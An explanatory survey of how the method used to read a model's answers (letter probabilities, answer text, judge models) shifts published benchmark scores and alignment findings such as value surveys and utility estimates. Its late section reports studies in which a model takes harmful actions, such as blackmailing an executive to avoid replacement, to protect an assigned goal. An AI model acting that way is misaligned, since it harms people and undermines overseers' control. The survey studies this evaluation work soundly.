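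Better rules miss fewer answers. Nowak and colleagues wrote a longer set of patterns for their experiment and report that the main ones handled about 98% of most models' outputs. But such programs also need a rule for outputs that match no pattern, and that rule can raise a model's score. The standard code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, picks an option at random in these cases, which will be right about one time in ten.

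The other approach is to have a second model read the reply. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) applies a series of patterns to the reply, then sends the question and the reply to GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini returns a reading, that reading overrides the patterns' result. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) also uses model judges instead of patterns, a choice made after checking both against 1,200 human annotations.

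A weak judge model can do more harm than crude pattern matching when extracting answers. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) found that small judges often worked out the correct answer themselves instead of extracting the one in the reply, which would credit the tested model with the judge's knowledge. Its pipeline for multiple-choice questions tried 12 patterns, then searched for the option texts. If both failed, it used a prefilled first-token readout, prompting the model again with "So the correct choice is" and allowing only option labels as the next token. Labelling errors were still common.

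Training a small model for this task seems to work better. The accuracy of the answer extractors in *xFinder* (2024) varied by at most half a percentage point across a 16-fold range of model sizes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a judge with 210 million parameters on about a million labelled replies. The table shows how often each method's verdict was correct on MMLU.

| Method | Correct verdicts on MMLU (%) |
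|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 88.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B as judge, no special training | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 14B as judge, no special training | 98.6 |
| Trained judge, 210 million parameters | 98.5 |

The trained judge was trained on verdicts from the same large model that supplied the reference verdicts for this comparison, so the comparison may slightly overstate its accuracy. The judge takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor, so judging need not take much computation. Generating the replies still does, because each can be hundreds of tokens long, while a letter score needs only a single run of the model.

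Outsiders usually cannot choose the readout for closed models, so one ranking can mix two readouts. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, scores open-weight models by length-normalized log-probability and closed models by the text they write. A gap between the two groups could therefore come partly from the readout. Some closed models report enough token probabilities to allow a check. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of questions about fables, found that GPT-4o's option labels were consistently among the 20 tokens whose probabilities OpenAI's interface reported.

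### The case for probabilities

Ranking the options by probability is little disputed for base models. Even *Look at the Text*, which favours written answers, accepts that this was appropriate for models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their completions could not be interpreted.

A more ambitious defence of using probabilities is that asking a model a question can hide what it knows. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested this on knowledge of English. A direct test of grammar compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A second test shows the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asks which is better. The second test requires the model to report on its knowledge of grammar as well as have it.

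Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with question prompts on six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three GPT-3 models, using tasks that ranged from predicting the next word to judging whole sentences. Direct measurement nearly always did best, and the results from question prompts matched it less closely as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They could not test ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for its chat models, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains in models that are better at answering questions.

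Hu and Levy's result is easy to misapply to the dispute over first tokens, because neither arm of their experiment used written answers. The prompted arm compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2", which is how option-letter scoring works. Their evidence therefore favours answer-text scoring, which scores the text itself, over asking a question and reading the probability of a label. Wang and colleagues make a related point when they trace the problem to combining a prompted multiple-choice question with a probability readout, so the two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest.

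Probabilities can also keep distinctions that are lost in the written answer. In Guo and colleagues' test of written forecasts, Qwen3 14B answered 70 for 232 of 240 passages, so its forecasts barely separated easy passages from hard ones. Averaging the five permitted numbers, weighted by their probabilities after a prefilled opening, ranked the passages better, with an AUC 0.077 higher on average across four models. But as estimates of the chance of a correct answer, even these averages had a slightly larger squared error than a constant guess of 50%.

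## Case reports of one benchmark with several scores

The experiments described so far changed the readout on purpose. The readout can also differ unintentionally when two groups run a benchmark of the same name with different code, and their published scores can then differ as a result. The best-known case is from 2023 and concerns MMLU.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested every model with EleutherAI's evaluation harness. Users noticed that Meta's first Llama models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the scoring code. Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, and HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, had a third version of the scoring code.

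All three programs gave the model five solved examples, then the question with its four lettered options, then "Answer:". The wording differed slightly. For example, the harness left out the opening line that names the subject and put "Choices:" above the options.

The larger difference was in what the programs compared. Berkeley's code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM let the model produce its most probable token from the whole vocabulary and gave credit only if that token was the right letter. The harness, as of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each with its letter, such as "B. breathing mask". If a line break is the most probable token and " B" is the most probable of the four letters, Berkeley's code marks the breathing mask question right and HELM marks it wrong. The harness could mark it right or wrong, because its score also includes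 the probabilities of the words after the letter.

| Model | Four letters (Berkeley) | Any token (HELM) | Full answers (harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Llama 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Llama 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| Llama 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
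| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Llama 65B led Falcon 40B by about eight points when the program compared letters, but trailed it by about four when it compared full answers. The switch to full answers also moved Falcon 7B from last place to fifth. The three larger Llama models lost 9 to 15 points, while the three weakest models, which had scored near chance on letters, gained 7 to 10.

The first two columns are close, so it mattered little whether the letters were compared with all tokens or only with each other, probably because the five solved examples had taught the models to reply with a letter. If the prompts had been identical, HELM should almost never have scored higher than Berkeley's code, since a letter more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. Yet HELM scored higher for five of the eight models, so some other detail, perhaps the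 wording, must have changed the scores by a point or two.

### What became of the leaderboard

Volunteers rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match Berkeley's method, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard with the new code. The scores in the table above therefore come from old software and old models, and the current harness does not reproduce the last column.

Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's benchmarks in June 2024. According to its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, models had reached human level on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and some had possibly trained on test questions. Hugging Face had also kept the leaderboard on one version of EleutherAI's harness so that its scores stayed comparable. EleutherAI continued to change the harness, so anyone who tested a model with a newer version could get a different score from the leaderboard's.

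Another correction, in February 2025, changed how written answers were read. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes rescoring all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024 on hard maths problems. The old program missed correct answers that did not follow a fixed closing sentence. With a better program, the average score rose by 4.66 points, and the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled. The top four models on the overall leaderboard kept their places, but some others climbed 200 places or more.

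A month later, burtenshaw announced in a post on the company's site that the leaderboard had been retired. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

### The same models in two testing packages

In *Beyond Metrics*, Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) ran Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models through the harness and through OpenCompass, another open-source package. They used the same prompts in both, without solved examples. They report that OpenCompass compares the option letters, while the harness scores each letter together with its answer text. They calculated the harness's score with and without dividing it by length.

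| Benchmark | Model | OpenCompass | Harness, plain sum | Harness, per token | Harness, per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 58.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 70B | 66.5 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Mistral 7B | 64.6 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 70B | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Llama 2 70B | 25.1 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
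| HellaSwag | Llama 2 70B | 82.3 | 64.8 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

On OpenBookQA, Mistral 7B beats a model ten times its size in OpenCompass but loses to it under every version of the harness's score. The widest gap is on MedQA, where Llama 2 70B answers half the questions correctly in the harness but scores near chance in OpenCompass. All four models scored between 22.9% and 25.1% on MedQA in OpenCompass, so the low scores probably come from the setup rather than the models' medical knowledge.

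In the HellaSwag row, OpenCompass reports 74.0% for Llama 2 7B. Gu and colleagues measured 41.4% for that model when they scored answer letters, even with five solved examples, and 78.9% when they scored answer texts. OpenCompass therefore probably scored the texts on this benchmark, despite the paper's general description.

The MMLU rows suggest one reason why full-answer scoring can hurt a strong model. When the prompt lists the options, a model that has written "B." can copy the rest of option B almost with certainty. The plain sum therefore stays close to the letter's log-probability, as it does for Llama 2 70B. Dividing by length can make a longer wrong answer score higher than the correct one. Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.60 and a wrong letter 0.30, and copies both answers' text perfectly. The log-probabilities are −0.51 and −1.20. If the correct answer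 is three tokens long and the wrong one nine, the per-token scores are −0.17 and −0.13, so the wrong answer wins because it is longer.

Pimentel and colleagues found that right and wrong options had similar lengths in all four datasets, and that on MedQA, dividing scores by length seemed to create a length bias instead of removing one. This division may also explain part of Llama 65B's loss in 2023, but the Hugging Face post describes it as optional and doesn't specify whether the published figures used it.

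### Two published scores for Llama 3 8B

A model's published score can also differ between sources. Gu and colleagues collected published results from six sources for seven open models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. Llama 3 8B scores 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's model card. Both evaluations used 25 solved examples, so the label "25-shot ARC-Challenge" accurately describes either score.

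The tests that Gu and colleagues ran themselves make it possible to split up the difference:

| Readout | Normalization | Solved examples | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | None (plain sum) | 5 | 53.6 |
| Answer text | Per token | 5 | 56.8 |
| Answer text | PMI | 5 | 57.1 |
| Answer text | Per character | 5 | 58.4 |
| Answer text | Per character | 25 (leaderboard) | 60.2 |
| Option letter | None | 25 (Meta) | 78.6 |
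| Option letter | None | 5 | 79.3 |

Most of the gap comes from whether the model is scored on answer texts or letters, a difference of 18.4 points with 25 examples and 20.9 with five. The choice of normalization moves the answer-text score by at most 4.8 points. Going from five examples to 25 adds 1.8 points with answer text and subtracts 0.7 with letters. Those two changes don't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because Gu and colleagues picked their five by hand and the other testers did not.

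Only part of the 20-point difference comes from tokenization, because letter scoring also shows the model the options. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) cites questions such as "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. GPT-4o classified 31% of ARC-Challenge questions as hard to answer without seeing the alternatives. A model's scores of 60% with answer text and 79% with letters therefore come from somewhat different tests.

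No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. With five examples, switching from PMI-normalized answer texts to letters raises Llama 3 8B from 57.1% to 79.3%, but lowers Llama 2 7B from 54.2% to 52.6% and MPT-7B from 45.7% to 27.9%. The gap between two models can also change. Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the leaderboard and by 11 points in Meta's figures.

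Readers often can't tell which evaluation setup produced a model's score. In the table compiled by Gu and colleagues, a question mark means that a source either did not document part of its setup or mixed methods across models. Two of the six sources have question marks: the Mistral 7B paper for both readout and normalization, and the Falcon paper for normalization.

### Changes of method between model releases

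If a developer changes the readout between two releases, the new model seems to have improved more than it has. Borchmann looked for such changes by scoring 12 models on ARC-Challenge with both readouts and checking which result was closer to the published one. Three developers appear to have switched from answer text to letters without announcing it.

| Earlier and later model | Published scores | Both with answer text | Both with letters |
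|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B | 57.4 → 92.9 | 57.4 → 64.2 | 79.6 → 91.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7 → 91.3 | 59.9 → 70.7 | 83.3 → 91.8 |
| DeepSeek 67B, DeepSeek V2 | 59.0 → 92.4 | 60.1 → 70.3 | 84.6 → 92.2 |

The published gains are 32 to 36 points, but using the same readout for both models reduces them to between 7 and 12. So about two thirds or more of each apparent improvement came from the change in readout.

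The developers' reports rarely describe the setup, so it has to be inferred from the scores. The inference is fairly safe for these six models, because each published score is within about two points of one measurement and more than 20 from the other. Borchmann's table labels DeepSeek 67B's score of 59.0 as obtained with the options visible, but it is so close to the answer-text result that the label looks like a mistake. The match is looser for some other models. For example, Google reported 71.4% for Gemma 2 27B, while Borchmann measured 65.8% and 90.0%.

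Comparisons between developers' published scores can also be misleading. Qwen 14B's published score of 84.4%, apparently obtained with letters, is 27 points above Llama 2 70B's answer-text score. When Borchmann tested both models each way, Qwen led by 7 points with letters and Llama led by 10 with answer text.

Borchmann notes that researchers had cited the gap between models and people on SIQA, a benchmark about social situations, as a sign that models might lack social common sense. The people who set the human baseline had seen all the answer options. Showing models the options too raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by about 24 points, and the best models then came within about 5 points of people.

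### Disagreements in 2025 and 2026

No prominent ranking or model card seems to have changed in 2025 or 2026 because of a token-probability readout. The closest case is the leaderboard's maths correction, which concerned written answers. However, the packages still give different scores. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the harness, HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, using the same nominal settings and 300 questions per benchmark. The highest and lowest scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias.

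With 300 questions, the standard error of a score is at most about three points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. On TruthfulQA, the harness compares the probabilities of the answer texts, Inspect compares the probabilities of the answer letters, and HELM presents the options together and then ranks them. Li and colleagues therefore describe the packages as running different tests under one name and don't attribute the gap to any single setting.

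Published scores can still disagree when models are tested on written answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, lists two published scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations: 58.29 in a report by Nvidia and 45.34 on the leaderboard of the benchmark's owner. *Rufus-Air* also lists three scores between 89.48 and 92.92 for a Qwen model on a 2025 maths competition.

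### How common the problem is

These cases show that the problem occurs in published work, but not how often. People investigate a score when it looks wrong, as Llama 65B's did, but hardly anyone would investigate a score that is one point too low. In *Mind the Gap*, that was the average effect of the space before the answer letter.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers took some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports. Developers reran the competing models under one setup in only eight of the 40 reports. Readers of those 22 reports can't assume that a difference in scores between two models comes from the models themselves. A copied score may still be comparable, and copying is sometimes unavoidable because the developer can't run the other model.

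Gu and colleagues also reproduce a 2024 chart from the HELM project that compares developers' own MMLU scores with reruns. The developers' scores tended to be higher, and the gap grew with the reported score. The chart covers many models, so it is less selective than a case report, but it doesn't separate the effect of the readout from other causes, such as a favourable prompt.

A real estimate would need a large collection of scores recorded with their setups. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) has started one, with more than 200,000 results by May 2026. It includes both of Llama 65B's MMLU scores as valid records, along with the difference in method. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides a possible counting rule, which flags a model and benchmark if the reported scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. On a scale from 0 to 100, this rule would catch Llama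 65B's 15-point gap but miss most effects of the space before the answer letter. It would also narrowly miss the 4.8-point difference that normalization makes for Llama 3 8B.

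## Alignment findings under different readouts

Alignment research studies whether AI systems have the goals and values that people intend. It often infers a model's values from its choices between labelled options, so its findings can depend on the readout, as exam scores can. Users questioned Llama 65B's MMLU score because it was far below the one Meta had published. A distorted measurement of a model's values is harder to notice, because questions about values have no right answers.

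### How a poll question becomes a "model opinion"

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew Research's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They use option-letter scoring with rescaled probabilities, but treat refusal separately. If A to D are opinions and E is "Refused", the two results are

$$P(\text{opinion } o) = \frac{p(o)}{p(A)+p(B)+p(C)+p(D)}, \qquad P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{p(E)}{p(A)+\dots+p(E)}$$

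They compare the first result with the public's answers using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, with neighbouring options one step apart. For $N$ options and a distance of $W$, the alignment score is $1 - W/(N-1)$, so a perfect match scores 1. By this measure, the models' answers differed from the American public's on most topics about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change.

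The score depends heavily on how sharp the model's distribution is, as an invented question with four options shows:

| | A | B | C | D | Distance from the public | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model that nearly always picks A | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Model with no preference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first model gives the most popular answer and the second favors no answer, but the second scores higher. Very sharp distributions do occur, as when OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Poll percentages show how thousands of people disagree, whereas the letter probabilities are one model's chances of beginning a reply with each letter. A model that would always give the same answer assigns it a probability near one, however divided the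 public is.

Sharpness may therefore explain part of the finding that training on human feedback made models less representative. Ada, a small base model, was the best match of the nine models for each of five groups of Americans, from very conservative to very liberal. It scored 0.822 with moderates, compared with 0.705 for text-davinci-003. A weak model with nearly even probabilities could get such a score without reflecting anyone's opinions. The finding that feedback training moved models towards liberal views should be less sensitive to sharpness, because it comes from comparing groups within one model. Text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than conservatives (0.721 against 0.683), while ada matched conservatives slightly better.

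Sampling answers would not necessarily make the distribution less sharp. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, a 2025 study of how models imitate demographic groups, asked OLMo-7B each poll question 100 times and recorded the option it chose in free text. The average Wasserstein distance between these answers and the letter probabilities was only 0.034, so the letter probabilities predicted the written answers well for that model and prompt.

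A larger change is to ask the model to write out percentages for the options. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, chose this method because they consider token probabilities poorly calibrated and because an earlier comparison had found that written percentages work better. The method also works on closed models. But estimating opinions is a different task from expressing them, and a model can estimate that 40% of a country holds a view without ever expressing that view itself. Written percentages are therefore useful for simulating a population, while repeated answers are better for finding out which opinions users will encounter.

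Letter probabilities can also indicate answers that a model would not give in writing. Wang and colleagues compared first-token and written answers on 414 of the poll questions. The two differed on 66.2% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. The 7B model refused about half the questions in its written replies. Santurkar and colleagues had reported low refusal rates, but for older models. Setting refusals aside and rescaling the remaining probabilities would assign Llama 2 7B an opinion on every question, including those it refused to answer in writing.

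On these questions too, Llama 2 7B's written answers varied less than its first-token answers when the options changed order, with an entropy of 0.41 against 1.19 under the loosest instruction. Refusals may explain part of this, because a model that always refuses a question is perfectly consistent. For Mixtral 8x7B, which is better at following instructions, the written answers varied more than the first-token answers (0.68 against 0.52).

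### The same values under three readouts

The most direct comparison of readouts for values is by Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. They used 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, trust and politics. Their models included Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, up to 72 billion parameters. They turned each model's answers into a distribution over the options in three ways:

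- **Token logits.** They applied the softmax function to the logits of the option labels alone.
- **Sequence perplexity.** They calculated the perplexity of each full answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", took its inverse, and rescaled the results to sum to one.
- **Generated text.** They sampled ten replies and counted how often each option appeared. A reply without a valid option counted equally towards all of them, so a model that never answered would look evenly divided.

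They then asked the same questions in three prompt styles: a plain instruction, a response prefilled with "Certainly! I would select option", and a solved example about which animal lives in water. In separate tests, they reversed the option labels or replaced the letters with numbers. None of these changes affects the meaning of the question, so a model with stable values should give the same answers.

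All three readouts changed considerably. Larger models were steadier, but Shen and colleagues still advise using several prompts with them. Neither logits nor text was consistently better when the prompt style changed, but text was steadier than logits on Llama and Qwen when the labels or their order changed. Models that were sensitive to the prompt style also tended to be sensitive to the labels; the mismatch rates correlated at 0.90 for logits and 0.93 for text. This suggests a general weakness in how these models handle the questions, which changing the readout is unlikely to remove.

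Sequence perplexity was the steadiest of the three, but the arithmetic may account for much of this. As in the full-answer scoring of MMLU, a model that has produced the letter can copy the rest of the option. If an answer has $m$ tokens and only the letter is uncertain, the inverse perplexity is the letter's probability raised to the power $1/m$, which flattens the distribution. With two answers of four tokens each, letter probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.63 and 0.37 after normalization. If a new prompt shifts the letter probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40, the perplexity figures become 0.53 and 0.47. The same change in the model lowers the first option by 30 points under the letter readout and by about 11 under the perplexity readout.

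Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but would measure nothing about the model. They therefore also tested whether each readout responds to information that ought to matter. When they told the models to answer as someone from one of six countries, nearly all the distributions moved closer to that country's real survey results. The distributions from token logits moved furthest for most models, while those from generated text barely moved for Falcon, Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because a moderate shift in probability often leaves the most likely answer unchanged.

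In their other test, Shen and colleagues compared values with actions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote everyday scenarios for each survey question, each with two actions that reflect opposite values. In a scenario for a question on the importance of family, a spouse suggests moving elderly parents into the home, and the character either prepares a room or proposes assisted living nearby. Each model rated the actions separately. Shen and colleagues then correlated the ratings with the probability the model had given to the matching survey answers.

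The correlations between survey answers and action ratings were mostly 0.1 to 0.3. They reached about 0.4 with generated text for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, but no readout was reliably better, and for the weaker models the correlation was absent or negative. So the choice of readout doesn't explain why survey answers predict action ratings so poorly. The link to real behaviour is untested, because the ratings are also answers to questions and the scenarios are synthetic.

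The values a model appears to hold can also vary with the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred preferences among 301 values from short decisions on everyday dilemmas, and again from long replies that listed arguments in order of importance. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly in five model families. Preferences from replies with five arguments also agreed poorly with those from replies with ten or twenty. Every answer in the study was written text, so token probabilities can't be the cause. At least some of the disagreement between a survey letter and a long reply would therefore probably remain even if the tester read the letter without error.

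### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether all of a model's choices fit one scale. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The prompt labelled the outcomes A and B, and the models had to answer with only a letter. The researchers sampled ten answers for each order of the outcomes and measured the strength of a preference as the share of the 20 answers that chose that outcome. Because they counted sampled answers, they didn't have to choose whether to read the probability of "A" or " A".

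They gave each outcome $x$ a mean utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices that the fit had not used, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit improved as models became more capable. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed highly correlated when the labels changed from A and B to Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or other pairs, and when the questions were in other languages. The claim that these models make coherent choices therefore survives the obvious changes of label.

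The treatment of near-ties is less well supported. When GPT-4o had no confident preference, it often picked A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and they average the two orders so that it counts as 50–50. In their example, GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the same option in both orders when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging improved the fit for most models, and they take this as strong evidence for their interpretation.

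A plain preference for one letter would produce the same pattern. Let $d$ be the model's real preference for an outcome in log-odds and $b$ its preference for the letter A. The average over both orders is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $d = 1$ and no letter preference, the model would choose the outcome 73% of the time. With a letter preference of $b = 5$, the average falls to 51%, so a moderate preference for the outcome looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover $d$ exactly, but 20 sampled letters are too few to estimate the log-odds when the model nearly always picks the same letter. This distortion would mostly affect outcomes of similar value and leave the broad ranking intact.

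Close comparisons matter more for the paper's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this rate instead of asking the model for it directly. They fitted the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country as $a \ln N + b$, where $b$ is now a constant for the country, and then found the numbers of lives with equal utility. If two countries share the slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. If the slope were 0.5 on their utility scale, which runs from about −3 to 3, a gap of 1.15 between the constants would give a rate of 10, and a gap of 0.95 would give 6.7. Small errors in utility become large errors in the rate, so a high correlation between utilities under different labels doesn't guarantee similar exchange rates.

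The rates also appear to depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. One of the paper's authors said in an online discussion that the rates move much closer to 1 when it does. This is an informal report without published figures, but a deployed model would probably reason before making this kind of decision.

### Whether stated preferences motivate a model

A coherent ranking would be more worrying if models acted on it. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that they do, though it comes from stated choices rather than actions. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

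Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Half the prompts named an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other half named one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promise.

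| Comparison | How often the first version won | Model and task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | Not summarized |

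The other three comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could notice. The interval in the first row includes a small effect but excludes one as large as the change from "skilled" to "world-class".

This is good evidence that coherent choices need not act as incentives. It doesn't show that the choices are an artifact of the letters A and B, since the same coherence appeared in new models. It also doesn't rule out every influence on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference for one country's citizens could therefore affect how a model allocates aid, even if it doesn't affect the quality of a translation.

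### From an answer token to a harmful action

Most results so far suggest that a forced choice is a poor guide to behaviour, but Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) found almost perfect agreement between the two in one case. Their paper, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studies situations in which a model can protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. In a well-known test of this type, a model manages a company's email and can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Such tests usually count harmful acts in sampled output, so their headline rates don't depend on token probabilities.

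Jaipersaud and Creager paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, and tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the shortest version, the prompt describes the conflict in a few lines and the model answers with one of two letters. The difference between the letters' logits gives the probability $w$ that the model chooses harm. The letter stays in the transcript, and a second instruction asks the model for a tool call, a structured command for a program to carry out. The model can call one tool to do the harm or another to decline. The experimenters also inserted each letter themselves, to see what the model does after a choice it would rarely make.

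After a harmful letter, the model made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time. After a refusal letter, it did so about 3% of the time. Adding up the two routes to a harmful action gives

$$P(\text{harmful action}) \approx 0.034 + 0.947\,w$$

If the model has an 80% chance of choosing the harmful letter in a conflict, the conflict therefore has about a 79% chance of ending in the harmful call. Across 12,600 responses, letting the two constants vary between conflicts hardly improved the predictions.

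The design makes agreement likely, though. The model sees its own answer immediately before it acts, and each answer corresponds to one of the only two tools available, so it only has to act consistently with that answer. All the facts it needs are in the prompt. Most conflicts were also one-sided, with harmful-action rates near zero in 62 and near one in 135, which leaves few close cases for the readouts to disagree on. The experiment shows that the chosen letter carries over to the model's next action, but it doesn't test whether the letter's probability would predict an action by a model that had not first stated a choice.

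The rest of the study comes closer to that test. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote fictional scenarios for 94 of the conflicts and had the model respond in several ways. Another language model classified the free responses as harmful, refusing, or neither.

| Setting, same 94 conflicts | Harmful outcomes | Either harm or refusal | Harmful share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, choice of two letters | 37.5% | 100% by design | 37.5% |
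| Scenario, one written sentence | 47.8% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Scenario, one tool call | 73.8% | 86.9% | 84.9% |
| Mailbox, harmful action stated | 45.3% | – | – |
| Mailbox, action must be inferred | 25.4% | – | – |
| Mailbox, facts must also be found | 2.8% | About 16% | About 18% |

The first three rows use the same scenario, and the harmful rate nearly doubles when the model answers with a tool call instead of a letter. A safety tester who relied on the letters would have underestimated how often this model issues the harmful command. In the last setting, the tester would have overestimated it by a factor of 13.

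Adding the scenario also changed the letter probabilities. If $d$ is the logit difference in the short prompt, the difference with the scenario was about $-7.53 + 1.10\,d$. A conflict with $d = 0$, where the harmful probability was 50% in the short prompt, therefore drops to about 0.05%, while one with $d = 10$ is still at 97%. The conflicts mostly kept their order (rank correlation 0.69). A short forced choice seems useful for finding the riskiest conflicts, but not for estimating a rate.

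Refusal explains only part of the low rate in the last row. Jaipersaud and Creager point out that 84% of those runs ended in neither harm nor refusal, which includes escalating the problem or taking a safe alternative. Compared with the single tool call, the share of runs that reached a decision (harm or refusal) fell about fivefold, and so did the harmful share of those decisions. The rate is uncertain because one author agreed with the classifier on only 25 of 30 runs, and mislabelling a few runs in a hundred could double a figure of 2.8%.

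### Names that split into several tokens

Tokenization of the prompt can also affect an alignment finding. Many bias tests change only a person's name in a question and attribute any difference in the answer to race or gender. Tokenizers keep common names whole and split rare ones, and White and male names are more likely than others to be a single token. Replacing Nancy with Nichelle may therefore change the number of tokens as well as the race that the name suggests.

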